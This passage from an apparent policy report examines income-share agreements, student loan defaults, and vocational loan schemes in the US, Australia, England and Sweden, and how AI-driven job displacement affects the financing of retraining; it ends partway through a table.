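MDRC's final report followed in April 2025. As Holzer and Socolow summarize it, just over half of all participants were reporting their earnings as required, and 37 percent of those who owed payments were up to date. People with more education did substantially better on every outcome. Most trainees finished their courses, and a strong majority of those asked believed the training had helped them get a better job, but only about 40 percent thought it was worth the time and money.

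Social Finance's *Workforce & Education Investments, Financing Workforce & Talent Innovators* gives a different figure from the same report, with 43 percent of participants in compliance. The figures may differ because the 43 percent counts people who had permission not to pay, while the 37 percent covers only those who owed money. By either figure, most participants had fallen behind.

The wage results look much better. People who had jobs before training earned an average of $29,207 a year, and those who were employed and reporting their income afterward earned $46,904, or 61 percent more. Employed people who answered MDRC's survey averaged $52,385.

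These averages cover different groups of people, and the later ones leave out anyone without a job. Nearly half of the participants were not reporting their income, and only about a quarter answered the survey. People who had done badly may have been less willing to respond. The evaluation also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from the courses. Trainees in their twenties often earn more as they gain experience, and some of these trainees enrolled during the pandemic, when jobs were unusually scarce.

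A fund with this design can lose money even if most trainees reach the payment cap. If the cap is 1.3 times the amount financed and trainees who don't reach it pay nothing, 77 percent have to reach it for the fund to recover its money. If only 37 percent did, the fund would get back 48 cents on the dollar. The actual recovery could be higher, since some trainees who are behind have paid something, or lower, since many who are up to date will never reach the cap.

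### Why trainees fell behind

In the interim results, 51 percent of people responsible for their own payments were not reporting their income. At least 36 percent of those not reporting, or about 18 percent of everyone responsible for their own payments, had previously had their payments paused because they were out of work or earning too little. Any who were still in that position owed nothing, but the company collecting payments may have billed them anyway, so they can appear in the records as people who have not paid.

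Other graduates earned more than the threshold and still struggled to repay. Program operators told Holzer and Socolow that these graduates put rent and other immediate bills first. That is understandable for someone who goes from earning $29,000 a year to $46,000 after months without steady pay. The threshold doesn't account for savings, children or credit card debt.

More than a third of respondents to MDRC's survey did not find the terms easy to understand. Many interviewees could not say how many dollars they owed. Some had thought they would have to pay only if they found work in the field they had trained for, and two realized only after starting training that they might pay more than under an ordinary loan.

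During the study, all four schools had to switch to new companies to run the agreements and collect payments, which meant re-entering and transferring trainees' records. Azurdia and colleagues think this disruption may have contributed to the missed reports and payments. Some trainees also found communication with the companies frustrating. Alchemy Code Lab, the software school, closed in 2023, before the study ended.

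Finally, some people may have decided not to pay. Many nonprofit funds avoid penalties and aggressive collection because they want to be kinder than ordinary lenders. Holzer and Socolow point out that this can teach borrowers that nothing happens if they stop paying. Nobody has measured how common such evasion is, and the records don't show whether a graduate ignored an email on purpose or because it made no sense to them.

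The right remedy depends on why people haven't paid. Stricter collection would recover money from people who are avoiding payment, but it would harm people who have no money and might only frighten those who don't understand the bill.

### What funders tried

Repayment by employers has the best record so far. At American Diesel Training Centers, companies such as Penske Truck Leasing took over the monthly payments of graduates they hired. According to Social Finance's *ADTC Career Impact Bond* (2023), employers covered payments for more than half of the participants, and for 83 percent of those in the second round of investment.

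The comparison with other trainees exaggerates the benefit, because these graduates had a guaranteed job as well as someone to pay for them. In the agreements that MDRC studied, anyone who left the first employer had to take over the remaining payments, although Social Finance describes these trainees as finishing with no payment obligations. Most of the people whose payments had stopped had left that employer. Trainees told the researchers that having to take over the payments could keep them in a job even if they found better pay or conditions elsewhere.

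The diesel school's flat payments suited mechanics, whose pay varies from week to week with overtime and bonuses. Trainees found the payments easy to understand, but lower earners' payments did not cover the cost of the course. Someone earning between $30,000 and $40,000 paid $150 a month for 48 months, or $7,200 for a $10,000 course. The fund would have lost $2,800 on that person even if every payment had arrived on time.

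Explaining the terms more clearly is a cheaper measure. Social Finance's *Student Bill of Rights* promises written summaries and tables of payments at different incomes. These tables would help people who can't work out 9 percent of a future salary, but not those who understand the bill and can't afford it.

Pollack's organization, JFF, tried more flexible terms in its own pilot. Trainees paid 0.6 percent of their income for each $1,000 borrowed once they earned $40,000. On a $10,000 course, a graduate earning $45,000 would owe $225 a month. Trainees in financial difficulty could pause payments for up to 12 months even if they earned more than the threshold, and anyone who paid early got a discount. The discount lets successful graduates end their obligation before they reach the $15,000 cap, but each one who uses it leaves less money to cover losses on other trainees.

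The UP Fund now offers loans to training providers and other organizations, which owe the money themselves and can get a lower interest rate if they achieve better results. It is also considering loans to schools that have to wait months for federal training money. Lending to organizations removes the problem of collecting from hundreds of individuals, but a trainee who needs tuition has to find a school willing to cover it or pay in some other way.

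### BloomTech and Prehired

Private schools have used harsher terms to collect. The best-documented case is BloomTech, a coding school that opened in 2017 as Lambda School and issued at least 11,000 income-share agreements. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that the school and its chief executive, Austen Allred, had deceived students about the agreements and their chances of getting a job.

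Under nearly all the agreements, graduates who earned more than $50,000 in a related field paid 17 percent of their pre-tax income until they had made 24 payments or paid $30,000. Missing one payment put a graduate in default, and the rest of the $30,000 became due immediately.

This clause could cost a graduate thousands of dollars. On a salary of $60,000, the payment was $850 a month, and 24 payments came to $20,400. A graduate who made six payments and missed the seventh, perhaps after losing a job, had paid $5,100 and now owed another $24,900. Without the missed payment, the remaining 18 payments would have come to $15,300, so missing it added $9,600 to the bill.

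BloomTech told students that the agreements were risk-free and were not loans. The CFPB concluded that they were loans, with an average finance charge of about $4,000. The school advertised that 71 to 86 percent of its students found jobs within six months of graduating, but it told investors the figure was closer to 50 percent, and some internal figures were as low as 30 percent. Allred once tweeted that an entire cohort had found jobs, and later admitted in a private message that the cohort had only one student.

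BloomTech also claimed to make money only when its students did, which is the main argument for ISAs as a check on quality. The claim was false, because the school sold many of the agreements to investors and was often paid before the students had finished the course.

The CFPB permanently banned BloomTech from consumer lending and barred Allred from student lending for ten years. It ordered the school to stop collecting from graduates who had not held a qualifying job in the past year, and it canceled the finance charge for some of the others. The fines totaled just over $164,000, or about $15 per agreement.

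Prehired, which trained people for technology sales, offered similar agreements. They took 12.5 to 16 percent of income for up to four years once a graduate earned $60,000, with the same $30,000 cap. A threshold that high protects graduates who end up in lower-paid jobs, but only if the school applies it honestly and the graduates know about it.

Regulators were already treating ISAs as loans before the BloomTech order. In March 2022 the U.S. Department of Education declared education ISAs to be private education loans, so funders had to provide the usual disclosures. The change gave students more protection but raised costs, and one of the companies collecting payments in the MDRC study left the market because of it. In April 2026, Holzer and Socolow wrote that not all of these arrangements are subject to the same federal and state rules as traditional loans, and they called for clear standards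 on disclosure, marketing and repayment.

### Who signs up

Even with honest schools and perfect collection, a private funder may attract too many trainees who expect to earn little, because they have the most to gain from paying a share of their income, while those who expect to earn a lot have reason to borrow in some other way. This problem, which economists call adverse selection, arises because trainees know more than the funder about their own prospects, and private sellers of wage insurance face it too.

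In a simple example, five people want to take the same $10,000 course. They expect to earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000 a year afterward, but the funder knows only the average, $50,000. It asks for a share of all their income for five years and wants to break even, ignoring interest. Because each person values the protection against low pay, they will sign if they expect to pay back no more than $11,000.

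| Round | People considering the agreement | Average expected income | Share needed to break even | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | $50,000 | 4% | The two who expect $60,000 and $70,000, and would pay $12,000 and $14,000 |
| 2 | Three | $40,000 | 5% | The one who expects $50,000 and would pay $12,500 |
| 3 | Two | $35,000 | 5.7% | The one who expects $40,000 and would pay about $11,400 |
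| 4 | One | $30,000 | 6.7% | Nobody |

The funder ends up with one customer, who pays $10,000 and gets no help from anyone else. The other four would have liked some protection, but not at the price the funder had to charge.

The result depends on how much people value that protection. If they were willing to pay up to $12,500, only the two highest earners would leave, and the market would settle at a 5 percent share with three customers. A payment cap can also persuade high earners to stay, but the funder then has to collect more from everyone else.

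The economists Daniel Herbst and Nathaniel Hendren argue that this kind of unraveling explains why private investors rarely offer such contracts to college students. Friedman had mainly blamed administrative costs. Herbst and Hendren used a survey of about 20,000 students who began college around 2012, which recorded the students' expectations and what actually happened to them. If students' forecasts predict their later earnings better than the facts a funder can see, such as their background, then students know something the funder does not.

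They tested a contract like Friedman's and three kinds of loan. Borrowers would have to repay the first loan only if they finished their degree, the second only if they found a job, and the third only if they avoided default on their existing student loans. Their model also allows for students who misjudge their prospects, cannot borrow elsewhere, or work less hard because they have less to lose.

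At Purdue, however, Mumford found no sign that weaker students were more likely to choose an ISA, judging by characteristics he could measure. But funders lose money to adverse selection because of differences they cannot observe. Two chemical engineers with the same grades may have different plans, one to join an oil company and the other to teach. The lower starting salaries of Purdue's participants could partly reflect such plans rather than an effect of the agreement.

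Many trainees, like most of those MDRC surveyed, would struggle to pay in any other way. This may limit adverse selection, because people who cannot borrow elsewhere are less likely to leave when the price rises. Displaced workers' circumstances vary more. A laid-off engineer with savings and a promising job lead can pay for a course directly, while someone with a bad back and no job offers would find an income-share agreement much more attractive. The funder may not be able to tell from their résumés which of them has better job prospects.

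A fund could reduce the problem by using better information about applicants, as Purdue tried to do by setting terms for each major. A government could also prevent the unraveling by requiring everyone who takes the course to join. In the example, all five people would then pay 4 percent and the fund would break even. The two highest earners would pay $12,000 and $14,000 for a $10,000 course, so they would not have signed voluntarily.

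## How training loans were repaid

Income-share agreements have covered only a few thousand trainees at a time, while governments have lent to millions. In the United States, borrowers who attended for-profit schools and community colleges have had the most trouble repaying, often after dropping out with small debts. Australia collected its training loans through the tax system, which prevents most missed payments, but it still expected to lose much of the money because few students finished their courses.

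### Defaults in 2026

*Student Loan Defaults Nearly Doubled In A Year* (Farrington, 2026) reports that 9.8 million Americans were in default on federal student loans at the end of September 2026, up from 5.2 million a year earlier. They owed $250.4 billion, about 15 percent of the debt that the Education Department manages. Another 3.5 million people were behind on their payments, 1.2 million of them close to default (Farrington, 2026, *1.2 Million Borrowers Are At Risk Of Student Loan Default*). These figures cover loans for everything from certificates to law degrees.

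The sudden rise is partly due to timing. The government paused payments when the pandemic began and shielded borrowers from the consequences of missing them until the fall of 2024, so several years of defaults arrived together. The New York Fed judged in *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (May 2026) that the largest wave had passed. The rate of new serious delinquencies has since fallen from 14.26 to 7.72 percent, according to Farrington's *New York Fed* (2026). But about 7 million people still had to resume payments after the government closed their repayment plan.

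Federal Student Aid (2026), the office that runs the loans, reports that more than 80 percent of borrowers in active repayment were up to date in March. That share excludes borrowers who had already defaulted. Counting the 9 million in default along with the 17.2 million in active repayment lowers the share to about 52 percent. This figure is rough because someone with several loans can appear in both groups. It is closer than the official rate to the 37 percent that MDRC found for income-share agreements.

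Most people in default seem to be short of money generally. The New York Fed found that 56 percent of new defaulters with a credit card were behind on their card payments, and nearly 40 percent of those with a car loan were behind on that loan. Their average credit score fell by 91 points, to 476, and a default typically stays on a credit record for seven years. A displaced worker who defaults on a training loan could therefore find it harder to borrow money for a car, which they may need to get to their next job.

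The government can also take part of a defaulter's wages, Social Security payments and tax refund. It has suspended these collections, but News From The States' *Collections are coming for millions of student loans in default* (2026) reports that they could resume as soon as 2027.

### Who defaults

Default rates varied widely by type of school. Among students who began repaying in 2017, the last group to have three normal years before the pandemic, 15.2 percent of community college borrowers defaulted within three years, compared with 7.1 percent of borrowers from public four-year colleges. Both figures come from *Community Colleges and Student Debt* (2026), a fact sheet from CCRC, a research center at Columbia University.

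Forster and Hollingsworth (2026), in *Student loan defaults hit record $233 billion with 1 in 5 borrowers*, report that 33 percent of borrowers from for-profit schools were at least 90 days behind, more than double the rate for public schools. Among the quarter of schools with the highest nonpayment rates, 76 percent were for-profit.

Repayment also varies with how students attended and whether they finished. The table shows results from a 2021 survey of 1,600 borrowers, reported in The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Borrowers With Certain Educational Experiences Appear More Likely to Default* (2024).

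| Borrowers | Share who had ever defaulted |
|---|---|
| Did not finish the degree or certificate | 59% |
| Finished | 23% |
| Studied part time for at least half their enrollment | 50% |
| Studied mostly full time | 28% |
| Studied only online | 52% |
| Studied only in person | 30% |

Many displaced workers would choose part-time or online courses because they have children or need to keep earning. The survey does not show that studying this way causes default. Part-time students are older on average and less likely to finish, and many study part time because they are already short of money.

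People who defaulted on student loans in late 2025 and early 2026 were 38.9 years old on average, compared with 36.4 before the pandemic. The payment pause explains some of the increase, since a person who would have defaulted in 2021 was four years older by 2025. But the New York Fed found that borrowers over 50 made up a larger share of defaulters than before, and that the change was more than a uniform shift of a few years in age. In MDRC's study, trainees over 35 had the worst repayment record.

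### Why small debts go unpaid

Among undergraduates, borrowers with the largest debts default least. The current figures fit the same pattern. People in default owe an average of about $25,600, compared with roughly $41,000 for all borrowers.

*What Went Wrong with Federal Student Loans?* (Looney and Yannelis, 2024) explains that a small balance usually belongs to someone who dropped out. The government limits how much an undergraduate can borrow each year, and most borrowers take the maximum, so how much they owe depends mainly on how long they stayed. In 2022 the limits for students who depended on their parents were $5,500 in the first year, $6,500 in the second and $7,500 in each of the next two. At those limits, a student who borrowed the maximum would owe $5,500 if they left after one year and $27,000 if they finished in four.

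Suppose a graduate and a dropout both repay their loans over ten years at today's undergraduate rate of 6.52 percent. The graduate pays about $3,760 a year. If the degree adds $15,000 to their annual pay, they keep more than $11,000 of it after the loan payments. The dropout pays $766 a year, but if their year of college did not raise their pay, all of that comes out of the wage they would have earned anyway.

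An earlier study by the same economists shows that many of these borrowers had little income to spare for repayments. *A crisis in student loans?* (Looney and Yannelis, 2015) linked federal loan records to tax data for 4 million people. Of the for-profit borrowers who left school in 2011, 21 percent had no job in 2013, and the typical borrower with a job earned about $20,900. The typical for-profit loan balance had risen to $10,500. Repaying that at 6.52 percent would take $1,460 a year, or 7 percent of the typical employed borrower's earnings.

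Community college borrowers did slightly better. They typically earned $23,900, and 17 percent were out of work. Students from for-profit and two-year schools made up almost half of the borrowers who started repaying in 2011, but 70 percent of defaults.

A small loan for a short course need not turn out this way. A worker who borrows $5,500 for a welding certificate and finishes it has the same balance as the college dropout, but also has the credential. A lender can therefore judge the risk of default better from a course's completion rate than from its price. The Pew Charitable Trusts found that among borrowers who dropped out, 37 percent of those who defaulted had left because they could not afford to continue, compared with 21 percent of those who never defaulted. Lending only for tuition may therefore cause some defaults by leaving students without enough to live on.

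Access to loans helps some students finish. CCRC cites an experiment by Benjamin Marx and Lesley Turner in which community college students who borrowed earned 3.7 more credits in their first year and were 11 percentage points more likely to transfer to a four-year college. Many community colleges still stay out of the federal loan program or leave loans out of their aid letters. Some fear they would lose access to federal grants if their default rates were high.

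### How easy credit attracted weak schools

Students at for-profit schools tend to be poorer before they enroll, which could explain their defaults even if the courses were sound. But Looney and Yannelis cite research in which differences in family income, age, race and academic preparation did not account for these students' poor results. Stephanie Cellini and Nicholas Turner found that for-profit students earned less five or six years after attending than they had before enrolling. They also did worse than students in the same subjects at public colleges, even after Cellini and Turner adjusted for differences between the two groups.

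The number of students at such schools has depended on federal rules. In the late 1980s, defaults rose sharply amid scandals at for-profit and correspondence schools. Congress responded by cutting off aid to schools whose students defaulted too often and requiring for-profits to get at least 15 percent of their revenue from sources other than federal student aid. More than 1,000 institutions closed or left the program, and the default rate fell sharply.

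Congress loosened the rules starting in 1998 and later let online schools expand. Between 2000 and 2010, enrollment grew by nearly 70 percent at the fifth of colleges with the worst repayment records and by about 13 percent at the fifth with the best. In 2011, the worst fifth had an average completion rate of 23 percent and a default rate of 20 percent, compared with 73 percent and 3 percent for the best fifth.

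Grants can also attract schools that teach little. After the Second World War, the GI Bill paid for veterans' education, and Looney and Yannelis describe a wave of for-profit schools that opened to collect the money while providing little instruction. The veterans who attended these schools lost time but left without debt.

Default rates are also an imperfect check on schools. The U.S. Department of Education requires a school to write a prevention plan if its default rate reaches 30 percent in a single year. But a school could lower its rate by steering former students into forbearance, which postpones payments while interest accumulates and keeps those borrowers from being counted as in default. Payments tied to income create a similar problem, because a graduate whose course was worthless may owe nothing each month and so never miss a payment.

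Bad courses also made the loans expensive for taxpayers. In 2018 the Congressional Budget Office expected the government to profit from student lending. By 2024 it expected the next decade's loans to cost $302 billion, more than the government would spend on Pell Grants for low-income undergraduates. Part of that change was due to more generous repayment terms.

### The repayment rules since July 2026

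Forster and Hollingsworth report that people who take out new federal loans now choose between one standard plan and one based on income. The standard plan has fixed payments over ten years for debts below $25,000, and up to 25 years for the largest debts.

The other plan, the Repayment Assistance Plan, charges a percentage of the borrower's whole adjusted gross income. The rate is 1 percent for incomes between $10,000 and $20,000 and rises by one percentage point for each additional $10,000, up to 10 percent. People with lower incomes pay $10 a month, and parents get $50 a month off for each dependent child. The government waives any interest that the payment does not cover and makes sure that the balance falls by up to $50 a month. It forgives whatever remains after 30 years.

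The plan is much less generous than SAVE, which the Biden administration introduced in 2023. In 2024, a single person under SAVE paid nothing on income below about $33,885 and, for undergraduate loans, 5 percent of income above that. The table shows yearly payments on a $13,000 debt at 6.52 percent interest for a single person without children.

| Salary | Standard plan | SAVE, with the 2024 threshold | Repayment Assistance Plan |
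|---|---|---|---|
| $28,000 | $1,810 | $0 | $560 |
| $45,000 | $1,810 | $556 | $1,800 |
| $60,000 | $1,810 | $1,306 | $3,000 |

The person earning $28,000 would take about 23 years to repay the debt. At $45,000 the plan offers almost no relief compared with fixed payments. Payments also jump at certain incomes, though by less than in income-share agreements. A raise from $40,000 to $40,001 increases the yearly payment from $1,200 to $1,600.

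Forgiveness under this plan would mostly help people with very low pay. Someone who earned $15,000 a year for 30 years would pay $150 a year and still owe about $8,500 at the end. At a 10 percent tax rate, this person could then owe up to $850 in tax on the forgiven balance, more than five years' worth of payments.

Federal loans rarely cover short courses, so the plan matters mainly to displaced workers who go back to school for a longer program, such as a two-year nursing degree, or who still owe money from a first degree when they lose their jobs.

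### Australia's VET FEE-HELP

Australia has run the clearest test of income-contingent loans for vocational training. Its VET FEE-HELP scheme began lending in 2009, mainly for diplomas. The government paid the training provider directly, and the student repaid through the tax system. In 2015–16, borrowers started repaying when their income reached A$54,126, at an initial rate of 4 percent of their whole income. The debt rose with inflation but carried no other interest.

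The scheme started small, partly because providers needed an agreement with a university to recognize their courses. The government dropped that requirement in 2012. It set no limit on fees, and providers received their money whether or not students finished or found work.

Students who expected never to reach the repayment threshold had little reason to care what a course cost. Recruiters took advantage of this. Some went door to door or visited remote and poor communities, describing the courses as free and offering free laptops to people who signed up. Some of the people who enrolled in online diplomas could barely read or had no computer skills.

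Simon Birmingham, the education minister who closed the scheme, set out its growth in 2016:

| | 2009 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Students with loans | 5,262 | About 272,000 |
| Amount lent | A$26 million | A$2.9 billion |
| Average course fee | A$4,060 | A$14,018 |

Many students also paid a 20 percent loan fee, which raised the debt for the average course to more than A$16,800. A graduate earning A$55,000 would have repaid A$2,200 a year and taken over seven years to clear the debt.

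Only about one student in five finished. If 1,000 people each borrow A$14,000 and 200 graduate, the government has lent A$70,000 per diploma. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, estimated that about 40 percent of the money lent would never be repaid. The tax office could collect from anyone who earned enough, so the loss would come mostly from the many borrowers who never did, rather than from evasion.

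The national auditor concluded in 2016 that the government had designed and run the scheme poorly and had failed to protect vulnerable students. By then, officials had banned inducements such as laptops and frozen each provider's lending, but only after most of the growth had happened.

A new program, VET Student Loans, replaced the scheme in January 2017. It limits most loans to A$5,000, A$10,000 or A$15,000, depending on the course, and covers only courses on an approved list. Providers had to apply again under stricter standards, and students must regularly confirm that they are still studying. Lending fell to a small fraction of its peak. Since 2019 the government has canceled debts for people whose providers misled them.

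Some of the people shut out by the new limits would probably have benefited from an expensive course. A student whose course costs A$20,000 and whose loan is capped at A$15,000 has to find the remaining A$5,000, which is the credit problem the original scheme was meant to solve.

### England's loans for adults

In 2013, England began replacing grants with loans for many older students in further education. Its Advanced Learner Loans pay fees for courses from roughly the level of A-levels, the exams that pupils take at 18, to bachelor's degree level. Employers deduct repayments from wages, at 9 percent of income above a threshold, and the government eventually writes off what remains.

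The government at first offered the loans to older apprentices as well. Only about 400 applied, despite the protection against low pay, and the government restored public funding for older apprentices within a year. Apprentices could reasonably ask why they should borrow for training that their employer also wanted. Officials have expected to write off a large share of what other adult learners borrow, because many of these borrowers never earn much more than the repayment threshold.

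The Lifelong Learning Entitlement gives people up to the age of 60 access to tuition loans worth four years of study, or £38,140 at 2025–26 fee levels. They can use the loans for full courses and, in selected subjects, for single modules. Borrowers repay 9 percent of income above £25,000, so a worker earning £30,000 would pay £450 a year. The government forgives any balance after 40 years.

The government scheduled applications for September 2026 and the first courses for January 2027, so the program has no repayment record. An earlier trial of loans for short university courses attracted far fewer students than planned. A 50-year-old with a mortgage may not want to take on debt even on these terms, or may not be able to stop working long enough to study.

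### Sweden's grant with an optional loan

Sweden addresses the loss of pay more directly by giving experienced workers a capped grant of up to 80 percent of their lost wages for as long as 44 weeks of full-time study. The program, called transition study support, began paying for courses in January 2023, and workers can add a loan if the grant is not enough. Applicants must be at least 27 and have worked for eight of the past 14 years, and the course should strengthen their position in the labor market.

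Tuition is free in most Swedish public education, so the loan mainly helps with living costs, and borrowers have already received most of their support as a grant. The American worker in the earlier example, who needed $10,000 for tuition and $15,000 for living costs, would pay about $3,480 a year for ten years on a 6.52 percent loan covering both. If a grant covered the living costs, the payment would be about $1,390 a year.

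The student finance agency could not keep up with demand. Many applicants waited months for a decision, some until after their course had started, which made planning hard for workers who had to arrange leave or turn down other work. Most early recipients were women. Many recipients also had jobs when they applied, so any rise in their earnings would not show how the support affects people who have already been laid off. The first students finished only in 2023, so there has been little time to see whether their pay rises permanently.

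### What limited the losses

Collecting repayments through the tax system solves several problems that private funds had. An employer or tax office already knows what a person earns, so graduates don't have to send in proof of income, and payments fall automatically when they lose a job. The United States, by contrast, garnishes wages and seizes tax refunds only after a borrower has defaulted.

But VET FEE-HELP had this kind of collection and still failed. Efficient collection recovers money from people who can pay, but it doesn't make a course worth paying for. It can even hide the problem for a while, because unpaid debts build up unnoticed when nobody is in default.

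Price limits reduce the loss from each bad course. If 40 percent of lending is never repaid, 1,000 loans of A$14,000 lose A$5.6 million, while 1,000 loans of A$5,000 lose A$2 million. But a low limit can make a good technical course impossible to run, and price limits do not stop providers from enrolling people who will never finish. Checks on providers address that enrolment problem more directly. They can work quickly, as the American rules of the early 1990s did, but they tend to weaken once defaults have fallen and would-be students and schools ask for wider access.

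This tension would be worse after a wave of layoffs. A government trying to retrain hundreds of thousands of people within a year would need many new courses before it had any record of their results. It would be safest to expand colleges with good results, but those colleges grew the least in the American boom of the 2000s.

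## How AI displacement differs from trade displacement

Most of the evidence on retraining comes from factory workers displaced by imports, or from young people and jobseekers on low incomes. AI has displaced few workers so far and seems to have slowed hiring more than it has caused layoffs. The workers most exposed to it are better paid than those who used Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and are spread across more places.

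For anyone financing a course, the biggest difference is that AI can affect the new job as well as the old one. Cheap imported clothing did not reduce the demand for nurses. But an AI system that replaces claims processors may replace them again after they retrain as programmers. Everyone who had trained for that job could stop repaying at about the same time.

### AI job losses in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which rules out mass joblessness from AI for now. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but the rate still fell from October because about 178,000 people left the labor force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The unemployment rate also doesn't measure why people lost their jobs.

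Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. By comparison, more than 200,000 Americans a month lost jobs to layoffs and closures of all kinds from 2023 through 2025.

The Goldman count could be too low because it leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that employers don't refill when someone quits. In Goldman's model, the net loss was about 11,000 jobs a month in June, more than twice the average number of announced cuts. The count could also be too high, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or cut staff to pay for AI that does not do their work.

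The number of announced job cuts also varies widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI's capabilities did not decline between those months, so the drop probably reflects a few large announcements and changes in the reasons companies gave.

The Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records instead of company statements. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers had about 19 percent fewer jobs in the exposed occupations than they would have had if employment there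 had kept pace with the rest.

The gap was 15 percent a year earlier on the same measure. The researchers first published a figure of 13 percent, which they calculated differently.

Several findings suggest that AI is part of the cause. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and the declines are in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where people mostly use it to assist with their work, employment is flat or rising. But the gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and part of it opened before ChatGPT's release. They therefore describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

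The study also found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Most of the gap among the young comes from reduced hiring, and people who never got a first job are not displaced workers.

The slowdown in hiring still matters to displaced workers, because retraining usually makes them beginners again. A 45-year-old accountant who learns to program will apply for entry-level programming jobs. The study groups people by age rather than by years in the occupation, so it cannot show whether older beginners face the same slowdown. But employers who need fewer junior staff have little reason to treat older beginners differently.

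### How fast it could happen

By one estimate, competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Layoffs attributed to AI total about a tenth of that over three and a half years. The comparison is rough, because the trade figure is an estimate of the total effect on employment, while the AI figure is a count of announced layoffs.

Forecasts of much faster displacement depend on assumptions. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, assuming it eventually raises productivity by 15 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In June, Briggs put the number of displaced workers at about 15 million over a decade. Goldman's August 2025 estimate, which used the same productivity assumption, was 6 to 7 percent, within a range of 3 to 14 percent.

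Earlier forecasts of job displacement have done badly. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) cites a well-known study that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. Similarly, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found that the occupations in which people could use AI most had more workers and higher wages in 2024 than in 2019. That period ended before the most capable current systems existed, so the finding is weak evidence about the next five years. It does show that an occupation can be highly exposed to AI without losing jobs.

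The timing of job losses may matter more than the total. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy grew and dropped in recessions. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman expects the current pattern of little hiring and little firing to last another year.

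If 15 million people lost their jobs to AI evenly over ten years, that would be 1.5 million a year. Recently, about 2.5 million people a year have lost jobs for all reasons. If half of the AI losses came in a two-year recession, AI would displace 3.75 million people a year during the recession, while other layoffs were also rising and few employers were hiring.

Trainees would then be looking for work in a weak job market, as many TAA participants did during the Great Recession.

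### Where the workers live and who they are

Import competition hit some places, particularly towns that depended on a single factory or industry, far harder than others. Workers there could improve their prospects by moving, as many did in the more favorable TAA study. Moving would help a displaced office worker less if employers everywhere were automating the same job. But most cities have many kinds of employers, so an office worker may not need to move to find different work.

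Some AI-exposed workers live in places with few alternatives. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) examined the 37.1 million people in the most exposed occupations. About 26.5 million worked in occupations whose workers are relatively well placed to change jobs. Another 6.1 million, mainly in clerical and administrative work, had poor prospects because of low savings, age, narrow skills or few local opportunities. Women made up 86 percent of this group.

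*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* reports that these workers make up 4.2 percent of the workforce it studied. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, they are most common in smaller cities, college towns, the Mountain West and parts of the Midwest. Their situation is the closest to that of the laid-off textile workers in Harlingen, Texas.

Anthropic found that workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are more likely than others to be older, female, well educated and well paid. It found no systematic rise in their unemployment since late 2022. Higher pay makes time in class more expensive. Someone who could earn $80,000 a year gives up $40,000 over six months, several times the price of most short courses.

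Early data on people who have lost AI-exposed jobs are discouraging. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei compares people who have lost such jobs since 2025 with other displaced workers. Those from exposed jobs needed roughly an extra month to find work, and a year after the job loss their chance of being unemployed was about 10 percentage points higher. Returning to full-time work took about five weeks longer for people aged 35 and over and three weeks longer for younger people. Mei classified workers by occupation, so some may have lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

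Mei considers these effects similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology. In those waves, displaced workers who were young, urban or college-educated lost about half as much in earnings over the following ten years as other displaced workers. Many AI-exposed workers have degrees, which may help them. But fewer are young, and workers who had spent a long time in one job did worse in the earlier waves.

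### What training did for workers from exposed jobs

The most direct evidence on retraining and AI comes from a paper co-written by Benjamin Hyman, who also wrote the favorable TAA study. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records from the main federal job training program from 2012 to 2024. In its latest version, training raised the earnings of people from highly exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. Trainees from less exposed occupations had large gains throughout.

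A gain of $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year, could support a loan. A trainee who put all of it toward a $13,000 debt at 8 percent would repay it in about 14 months. Adding $10,000 of lost pay to the debt would extend that to a little over two years. But the average gain in randomized trials would not cover the interest.

Workers were not randomly assigned to training. The first version describes how Hyman and colleagues instead matched each trainee with someone who had received only job search assistance. Both had to have left the program in the same year and come from the same broad occupation, with similar exposure to AI. The researchers also matched them as closely as possible on age, sex, education, location and other characteristics. The two groups had similar average earnings before the program, and the researchers used the difference in earnings afterward as the estimated effect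 of training.

Caseworkers decide who can enroll, and the researchers argue that this makes enrollment partly a matter of chance. It could also bias the results, because a caseworker who can fund a course for only one of two similar applicants may choose the one who seems more motivated, and that person might have earned more even without the course.

The data have other limits. Only 22 percent of the training records listed all the occupations the researchers needed, which left 108,215 matched trainees. The main results covered only people who had earnings in every quarter, though including the others barely changed them. Earnings data ended three quarters after the program, which is too soon to see whether a gain fades.

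The findings changed between versions:

| | First version, August 2025 | Latest version |
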